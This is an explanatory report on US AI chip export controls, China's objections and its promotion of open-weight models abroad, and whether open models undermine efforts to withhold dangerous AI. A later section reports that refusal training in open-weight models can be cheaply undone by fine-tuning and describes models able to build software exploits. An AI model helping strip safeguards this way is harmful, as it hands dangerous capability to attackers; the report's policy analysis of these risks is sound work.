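# China's opposition to AI export controls and its promotion of open AI models abroad

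## US chip controls and China's case against them

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and since November 2026 it has also restricted some rentals. The Chinese government condemns these rules as an abuse of export controls and says they slow development. Chinese companies publish some of the world's strongest AI models for anyone to download, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi, and the government presents China as the country that shares AI. The dispute over chips came before the promotion of open models, and both concern who decides how far AI spreads.

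An advanced AI chip is a processor built to multiply and add numbers many trillions of times a second. Training a large model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output improves. Developers do this with thousands of linked chips over weeks or months, and running the finished model also requires chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan.

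A trained model's weights are stored in a file. The developer of an open-weight model posts that file, and anyone with the hardware can run or modify the model, though the training data and code may stay private. Users can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host. An export control forbids sending a technology abroad or requires a government licence to do so. This kind of rule suits chips, because they are expensive physical objects made in a handful of factories, but it doesn't suit a file that anyone can copy.

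### How the controls grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and semiconductor manufacturing, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with chip-to-chip links slow enough to stay within the rule's limit. The 2023 update restricted those chips too. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the update's aim as closing loopholes around chips critical for military advantage.

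The 2023 rule also tied the licence requirement to a company's nationality. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, just as its parent in Shanghai did. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance restating this requirement, apparently because some in the industry had overlooked it. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the guidance.

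In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) imposed controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It also widened the use of the "foreign direct product" doctrine, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Much of Beijing's later complaint is about that doctrine.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it loosened the controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials would review sales to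 China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case.

Throughout this period, a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia and use them over the internet, an arrangement known as remote access. This was possible because the Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

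### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule leaves the old interpretation partly in place and controls the chips instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

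"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

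Those are modest clusters. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the cluster's total was about 32 million TPP. A company renting that cluster today would be well over twice the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because data centres that share resources as a unified whole are counted together.

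The exporter must apply for a licence in the first instance. If a data centre already has its chips and later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must apply. Officials review applications case by case, and the companies involved must investigate who ultimately owns their customers. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

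A separate provision requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The remote-access requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Chinese firms can also still rent computing capacity in the United States, according to Bloomberg reporting that Stan summarises in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

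### Beijing's arguments

Both of the ministries that speak for China on this subject responded on 17 November, and nearly everything in their statements had a history.

Chinese officials most often accuse Washington of stretching the meaning of national security too far. China's Commerce Ministry made this charge in December 2024, on the day of that month's controls. Its spokesperson He Yongqian repeated it on 4 June 2026, days after the guidance on overseas subsidiaries, accusing the US of having "repeatedly abused export controls under the pretext of national security", as Global Times reported in *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Both ministries used nearly the same words in November.

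This is a political argument with a legal one underneath, and it has some merit. The remote-access rule applies to every large Chinese customer, whether or not it has military ties. The January 2026 loosening also supports Beijing's case, because President Trump had announced the H200 sales a month earlier together with a 25% cut for the US government, which is hard to reconcile with treating the chips as a danger to the nation. However, the exemption for recommendation systems suggests that the drafters tried to separate harmless uses from the rest. Beijing also accepts national security as a reason for export controls, and cited it when tightening controls on drone exports to the US in August 2026.

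"Long-arm jurisdiction" is the Chinese term for American law reaching into other countries' trade. The Commerce Ministry applied it to the foreign direct product doctrine in December 2024. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used it again on 17 November 2026 and called the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The claim about jurisdiction is accurate, since a Malaysian company renting Malaysian servers to a Chinese customer now needs permission from Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face consequences including import restrictions and a lower standing under US export rules.

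States have disagreed for decades about whether any of that is unlawful. The United States claims that its authority over an item continues after the item leaves the country. China adopted a version of the same position in October 2025, when it claimed control over foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended that measure a month later as part of a trade truce.

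The complaint about supply chains, which appears in the June 2026 statement and both November ones, is economic, and it is the one that data could settle. In a first count, the research firm SemiAnalysis found $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). That is a real cost, mostly to cloud and server companies. It is weaker evidence of the threat the ministries allege to the stability of global semiconductor supply. Shortages or price rises well outside the AI trade would be stronger evidence. Beijing has also used supply chains as a weapon. In December 2024, one day after the American controls, it banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and munitions.

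A newer argument is that the US has broken its word. In November, the Foreign Ministry complained of a breach of "common understandings reached by the two sides". The Commerce Ministry cited a higher-level agreement, the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", in a statement carried by Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). He Yongqian's June statement did not make this argument.

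Presidents Trump and Xi agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Under its published terms, the US suspended a rule extending its export blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), but did not promise to leave chip rules alone. Beijing seems to have in mind an unwritten bargain, which Stan describes, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting critical minerals. If that bargain existed, the November rule strained it badly. Outsiders cannot establish its terms, though, and US officials also complain that rare-earth magnets arrive too slowly.

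The last argument, about development, has the widest audience. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington unveiled that year's update to its chip controls. Without naming the United States, the document opposes forming exclusive groups to keep other countries from developing AI, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion. Xi discussed AI and developing countries again in a July 2026 speech. The Foreign Ministry's narrower November statement refers to the suppression of China's own high-tech industries.

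The November rule strengthened the broad version of China's case. A Brazilian company that wants to build its own AI data centre in Brazil now needs an American licence for the chips, while an American company building one there does not. The narrow version, that controls hurt Chinese companies, is in tension with another argument in the Chinese press, made in a June 2026 Global Times commentary headlined "Higher walls, stronger innovation". Both can be true, because controls could slow Chinese companies and also push them to build substitutes, but the more successful the substitutes are, the less the controls hurt those companies.

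### The American answer

The US case for controls starts from the fact that the same AI model can serve civilian and military users. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can do so for a bank or an intelligence service, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. On this view, a rule that covered only military customers would miss most of the danger, because a military can adopt a model trained by a commercial laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the uses it fears: weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the Biden White House, gives similar reasons, including mass surveillance.

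If controls on chip exports are justified, the remote-access rule follows almost automatically. A rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, so a shipping ban that permits renting mostly changes where the data centre is located. Washington can also point to SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. In late November the Commerce Department blacklisted the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates over concerns about chips being diverted to China, as Shilov reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026). If those concerns are right, the licence requirement for Southeast Asia addresses a real problem.

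American officials weaken their case by repeatedly giving a second reason for the controls, which is to keep America's lead in AI. The same White House document called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). One can defend a lead in AI as a security interest, as many in Washington do, but it is a much broader interest than keeping chips from weapons designers. Beijing's charge of overstretch is strongest against this second reason.

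On 12 December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), alleging that the October 2022 controls broke its rules against discriminating between members and restricting exports. The US agreed to consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute, but said the WTO has no authority to review questions of national security. It relies on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The US reads "it considers" to mean that each country decides for itself what is necessary.

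WTO panels have rejected that reading. One did so in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and others did so three days before China filed, in cases over American steel and aluminium tariffs. So China might well have won a ruling that the controls are reviewable, though the US could still have argued that they qualify for the exception. A victory would have changed little in practice, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeal body, which has lacked the judges to sit since December 2019. As of 2025 the case was still at the consultation stage, with no panel appointed, so no tribunal had examined Beijing's most clearly legal argument.

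### Threats and what followed

The June 2026 statement ended with a call for the US to correct its practices. In November the Commerce Ministry again asked for talks, but said China "will take countermeasures" if the US insisted on going its own way. This was stronger language than June's, but still a milder response than in December 2024, when Beijing imposed the metals ban within a day.

China had shown during the truce that it would retaliate over other matters. On 5 August 2026 it put six US entities on a countermeasure list, tightened drone exports and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, as China Daily reported in *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). It took these steps in response to restrictions by the US telecommunications regulator and American sanctions over Xinjiang. The ministry called China's response "overall restrained".

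Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Both were warm in public, but their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing had an easy way to retaliate, because its ban on the three metals was suspended only until 27 November and would return if the suspension lapsed. As of 5 December, however, it does not appear to have announced any countermeasure against the remote-access rule. The truce runs to 10 January 2027, five weeks before foreign data centres must have their licences.

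## China's offer of open AI to developing countries, and how widely its models are used

China objects to the chip controls partly on behalf of developing countries, and since the 2023 Initiative it has tried to support that objection by offering them help. It released the most detailed version of this offer on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own plan, which included exporting American AI to allies.

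### The Action Plan of July 2025

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points. The first three urge governments, companies and researchers to develop AI together and use it in factories, farms, hospitals and schools. Later points cover data sharing, energy and water use, technical standards, and AI in public services. Point 11 makes the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, and point 13 encourages companies and researchers from different countries to keep in contact. Points 4, 5 and 12 contain the main parts of the offer to developing countries.

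Point 4, on computing, proposes faster construction of clean power, networks and data centres, a common standard for computing power, and help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It does not commit anyone to supplying chips, which is a large gap because a ministry or university can do little with a free model if it has no hardware to run it on.

Under point 5, governments, companies and universities would build open-source communities across borders, run secure platforms for them and write safety guidelines for them. They would also share technical documentation, including for APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another. Chinese officials usually say "open source" for what engineers would call "open-weight". Strictly, an open-source model comes with its code and training data as well as its weights, as Lim and Wen (2026) explain in *As US ups stakes on AI,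 can China win over the world*.

Point 5 promises the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology resources, without defining the term, and the plan never mentions model weights. China could therefore keep its strongest models closed without contradicting the plan.

Point 12, on capacity building, lists joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets, cooperation on infrastructure, and events to match AI suppliers with buyers. It is addressed to "leading countries in AI", so it applies to the United States as much as to China. Point 10, on safety, proposes risk assessments, a testing system, and "categorized and tiered management", which presumably means stricter rules for riskier systems. The plan does not define the tiers or specify what developers would have to do for models in the top tier.

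The plan never mentions export controls. Point 2 comes closest, citing the need to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and the only chips the plan mentions are low-power ones, in the point on energy. The plan is therefore milder than the 2023 Initiative, which attacked technological monopolies and coercion.

The plan also contains no sums of money, deadlines or binding duties. Most of its sentences begin with "we need to", "we encourage" or "we support", and no body is responsible for checking progress. Diplomatic declarations are often like this, but it means a government could endorse the plan and do almost nothing without breaching it.

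### What Beijing added in 2026

China made firmer promises at the next year's conference, which Xi attended in person for the first time and opened with a speech on 17 July 2026. According to Xi's *Full text* (2026), China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. Xi was blunter about the United States than the plan was, though he did not name it, and called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

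Xi's speech had one line on open source, which said that countries should encourage it. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, interprets this as a restatement of existing policy, since the 2023 Initiative had a very similar line. He had expected Xi to endorse open source more strongly if Beijing were fully committed to it, because open models are China's biggest selling point abroad.

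Sheehan is also doubtful about the training places. The Chinese word seems to mean 5,000 people rather than 5,000 courses, which he thinks could be a "very modest program" unless the training is something like a doctorate. Dividing 1,000 places a year among roughly 130 developing countries would give each country seven or eight.

More broadly, he suspects that China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building and financing infrastructure overseas, because its economy has slowed and government revenue is shrinking. This worry seems most serious for data centres, which are expensive. Holding seminars and extending an existing weather service are cheap, so China could well keep everything Xi promised and still leave most of point 4 undone.

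The largest new institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

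SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standards office in China, lists WAICO's first 37 countries. It cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's population, though China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion people. The list includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries for which the US began requiring chip licences in November. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not on it.

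The treaty gives WAICO a broad civilian remit. According to the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), its functions include matching supply with demand among members, providing training, aligning technical standards, and working jointly on "an open-source ecosystem". He considers it a weakness that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, because WAICO could begin work with three members, two of which would make a quorum. Its money will come from annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and from donations by governments, companies or individuals, which the governing council must approve. The agreement leaves the amounts to be decided later.

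Outside analysts have mostly reserved judgement. An analyst at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" for now. Veronika Blablová, also at CEIAS, suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO mainly as a rule-making body, since Chinese officials talk more about development. If Blablová is right, the main question is whether WAICO will pay for projects. It is too early to tell, because the organisation is barely running.

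Xi took the offer to a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies. On 12 September he invited the other members to take part in WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). The next day he said that China would be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community" and would support joint work on large language models, as well as seminars and training courses. Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026), which contains this official English wording, gives no budget or starting date. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) used "zone" instead of "community", which makes the proposal sound more concrete than it is.

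### Why companies give their models away

None of these organisations makes models. What China has to share comes from its companies, and they have commercial reasons to publish weights.

One advantage of open release is reach. A start-up in Beijing can't match OpenAI's fame or sales force, but a free download makes its model available to developers everywhere at once, and those who build products on it have a reason to keep using it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compare this to Android, the phone system that many manufacturers and app makers organised themselves around. Outsiders also improve the models without charge. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, of which 1,792 were versions adapted by the community. In every size class, the best adapted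 versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases.

Openness also helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing research and models earns a company respect and attracts talented people, and that keeping a model closed would protect it from competitors only temporarily. Alibaba probably releases open models mainly to help its cloud business, since a company that tries Qwen for free may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba has also kept some of its largest Qwen models closed and sold access to them.

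A popular model needs many chips just to answer its users. In February 2025, weeks after its R1 model became famous, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from business users because it was short of servers. By then Microsoft and Amazon were already offering R1 from their own data centres. A company with too few chips can still make its model a world standard by letting others run it, though it gives up most of the revenue.

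Beijing has a further reason to welcome the popularity of Chinese open models. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, describes it as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the layers that an AI service needs, from chips and cloud computing up to the model. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, Schaefer describes WAICO as another way of moving the Global South onto that stack.

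This is a plausible account of the motive, but open weights are a fairly weak way of making anyone dependent. A government that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, whereas it could lose access to a closed American model. Dependence would come from other things, such as Chinese cloud contracts, Chinese chips, staff trained on Chinese tools and the need for new versions. The next version may also be closed. Schaefer notes that rising training costs tempt companies to charge for their best models, and that more powerful models are riskier to release.

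### Did the chip controls make China more open?

If American export controls made open models more attractive in China, the United States helped create the competitor it now faces. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of such an effect on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to use or change it.

The researchers chose four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. In a five-week window around each event, they compared weekly forks with the number in the week just before the event, separately for projects related to large language models and for other projects. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group associated with China and by 0.012 in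 the group associated with the US. The Chinese rise is about twelve times the American one but still small, equal to one extra fork per project every seven weeks.

Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association, and there are good reasons not to claim more. They had no direct record of where developers were, so they guessed from the time of day. They assigned forks made in hours 0 through 17 to China and forks made in the remaining six hours to the US. If those hours are in Universal Time, as is usual for GitHub data, the Chinese group also includes forks made during the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. A group that covers three times as many hours will also tend to start with more forks, so the same percentage rise would add more forks to it. That probably doesn't explain the whole twelvefold gap, but it could explain some of it.

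The timing of the controls also complicates the comparison. The week before the October 2022 controls overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when many developers were away, so some of the later rise may just be people returning to work. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other projects, which should remove part of that effect but would not remove the effect of a major release. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and developers fork a strong free model whether or not export rules have changed.

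Another explanation is that China was already promoting open source in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, before the first broad chip controls existed. Jin and colleagues note that both countries had favoured open-source AI by then. The controls may well have strengthened China's policy, especially by making computing scarce, but the GitHub counts can't separate their influence from that of the policy or of improvements in the models.

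### How widely people use the models

Most developers download open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American website. Shayne Longpre and colleagues analysed its records and found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of those from American developers at just under 16%. That autumn Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the site's most-downloaded family of language models. A South Korean study of 1,845 new models found that 49.3% were based on Chinese ones.

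These numbers show that Chinese models have become a standard starting point for people who build AI, but they are much weaker evidence of use by everyone else. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. The totals don't show which country the work is for, whether anyone kept using the model, or how its use compares with that of closed services such as ChatGPT, whose models can't be downloaded. Counts of derived models have a similar weakness, because many of these models are experiments with few users.

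Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, while US patents hardly mention them. They suspect that companies use the models but prefer not to disclose it in a legal document. They may be right, but patents would also rarely mention the models if American companies were avoiding them in commercial products.

The best figures for developing countries are Microsoft's January 2026 estimates of DeepSeek's share of AI use by country. The share was 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and about 25% in Iran. All four have since joined WAICO, but OpenAI doesn't offer its services in any of them, so DeepSeek faced little American competition there. Ethiopia, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Niger are a fairer test, and Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share there at 11% to 14%. That was well above its share in most rich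 countries, but other models still had most of the market.

These shares are rough estimates by Microsoft, a competitor of DeepSeek, which inferred them largely from data that its own products collect. They also mostly reflect use of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's servers. Someone in Addis Ababa who uses the chatbot depends on a Chinese service much as a ChatGPT user depends on an American one, and gets none of the independence that open weights are supposed to bring.

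Uganda has a better example of what Beijing says it is offering. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, took Alibaba's Qwen 3 and trained it further on Ugandan languages, most of which the large American and Chinese companies had neglected. When the resulting models, called Sunflower, came out in 2025, they understood most of the country's languages better than the leading general models did. Sunbird did not need Alibaba's permission or a Chinese aid programme. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme also used Qwen to build a new version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. Singapore is rich, but Sea-Lion also serves speakers of Indonesian, Burmese and other languages of poorer neighbours.

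Hardware is much harder to share than open models, as Malaysia's experience shows. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips, with DeepSeek's model available on it. Six days earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks within a day, and the trade ministry then described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed.

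## Whether open Chinese models defeat Western efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading

Some security writers think China's open models have made part of Western AI policy pointless, because model weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. By contrast, a chip project can still be abandoned, as when Malaysia backed away from a Huawei project within days of an American warning.

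Open Chinese models put at risk the Western aim of nonproliferation, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, whoever built the model. Another Western aim is to deny China the chips it needs to train and run advanced models. Publishing a model does little to undermine that aim, because it does not give the company that publishes it any more chips.

### The argument and who makes it

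The argument that open Chinese models defeat Western efforts is that withholding a dangerous model only delays the spread of similar capabilities. If an American company or the US government withholds a model because it could do serious harm, a Chinese company will publish a comparable one some months later. Once it does, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

The claim about safeguards is the easiest to support. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites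 an experiment in which researchers undid this training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's service for retraining its models, so closed models can have this weakness too.

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put less effort into export bans and more into securing their computer systems. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions push people towards AI that nobody supervises. He would build controls into the chips, under an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA.

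Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued instead in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important. He was worried mainly about Chinese state power, but the reasoning also applies to open release, because a laboratory with fewer chips should have less to publish.

Beijing's main statements on AI governance do not present open release as a way to defeat Western nonproliferation. The 2023 Initiative calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and in October 2026 China itself drafted export controls on AI models. The closest thing to a declared aim of defeating Western restrictions came from Z.ai, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models. Baptista and Chen reported that in August 2026 it presented its new GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted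 model Mythos. But Z.ai also argued on defensive grounds, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too.

### What the United States has tried to withhold

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. Its drafters had thus already accepted much of the argument, since the second exemption implies that there is no reason to control a closed model once a stronger open one is available.

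The next restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

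In June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models, from the Mythos and Fable lines, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models in case access is cut off again, so the directive probably helped China promote its own.

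Anthropic has put Fable models back on public sale since the shutdown, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a general capability index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos in late October, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

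By then Z.ai had published its challenger, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The release came nearly five months after the Mythos announcement. American policy does little to counter such a release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

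### A model of who has to wait

How much withholding an AI model achieves depends on who could get the same capability another way, and how soon. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically. People shut out of an AI model may steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having nothing after t years is e^(−λt).

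Publishing the model at once gives it to everybody, but it only helps those who would otherwise still be waiting. The expected gain at time t is therefore the model's full usefulness multiplied by e^(−λt). After one year, Commey's baseline rates give these results:

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Share of full value that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
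| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | about 0 | no substitute expected | about 1.00 |

Commey chose the rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. If Commey's rates are roughly right, withholding a model hinders defenders a little more than spies and organised criminal groups, which favours openness. But it also holds back low-skilled opportunists almost completely, and a government could reasonably withhold a model for that reason alone.

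A foreign open release undermines this last benefit. In the model, the rates of independent routes add together. A hypothetical attacker whose only route has a rate of 0.25 a year waits four years on average. If foreign companies also publish about one comparable model a year, the total rate rises to 1.25 and the average wait falls to 0.8 years. The attacker's chance of having the capability within a year rises from 22% to 71%. For an opportunist with no other route, it rises from zero to 63%.

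The mathematics is also least realistic here. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but a public release reaches everyone on the same day. Spies can't get the file before hospitals do, though they may well use it sooner. A constant rate also makes a release equally likely every week, whereas Chinese releases have followed American ones after a fairly steady delay, which defenders can plan around.

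Commey has a formula for whether they would finish in time. If selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the model becomes public after τ years, then the chance that the defenders are first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average to deploy. With λ at 0.95, a two-week window like the one Z.ai allowed gives a 9% chance, while the nearly five months between the Mythos announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights give about 54%. If defenders really work at that speed, a window of "only the months in between" is quite valuable.

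Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with default safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. But widening the range of assumptions raised the share for permanent control to 32%, so these percentages reflect the chosen assumptions more than they show which policy is best. The model is useful for identifying which quantities to measure, starting with how soon a substitute arrives.

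### How far open models trail in hacking

The most careful public test of a Chinese open model's hacking skill is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights.

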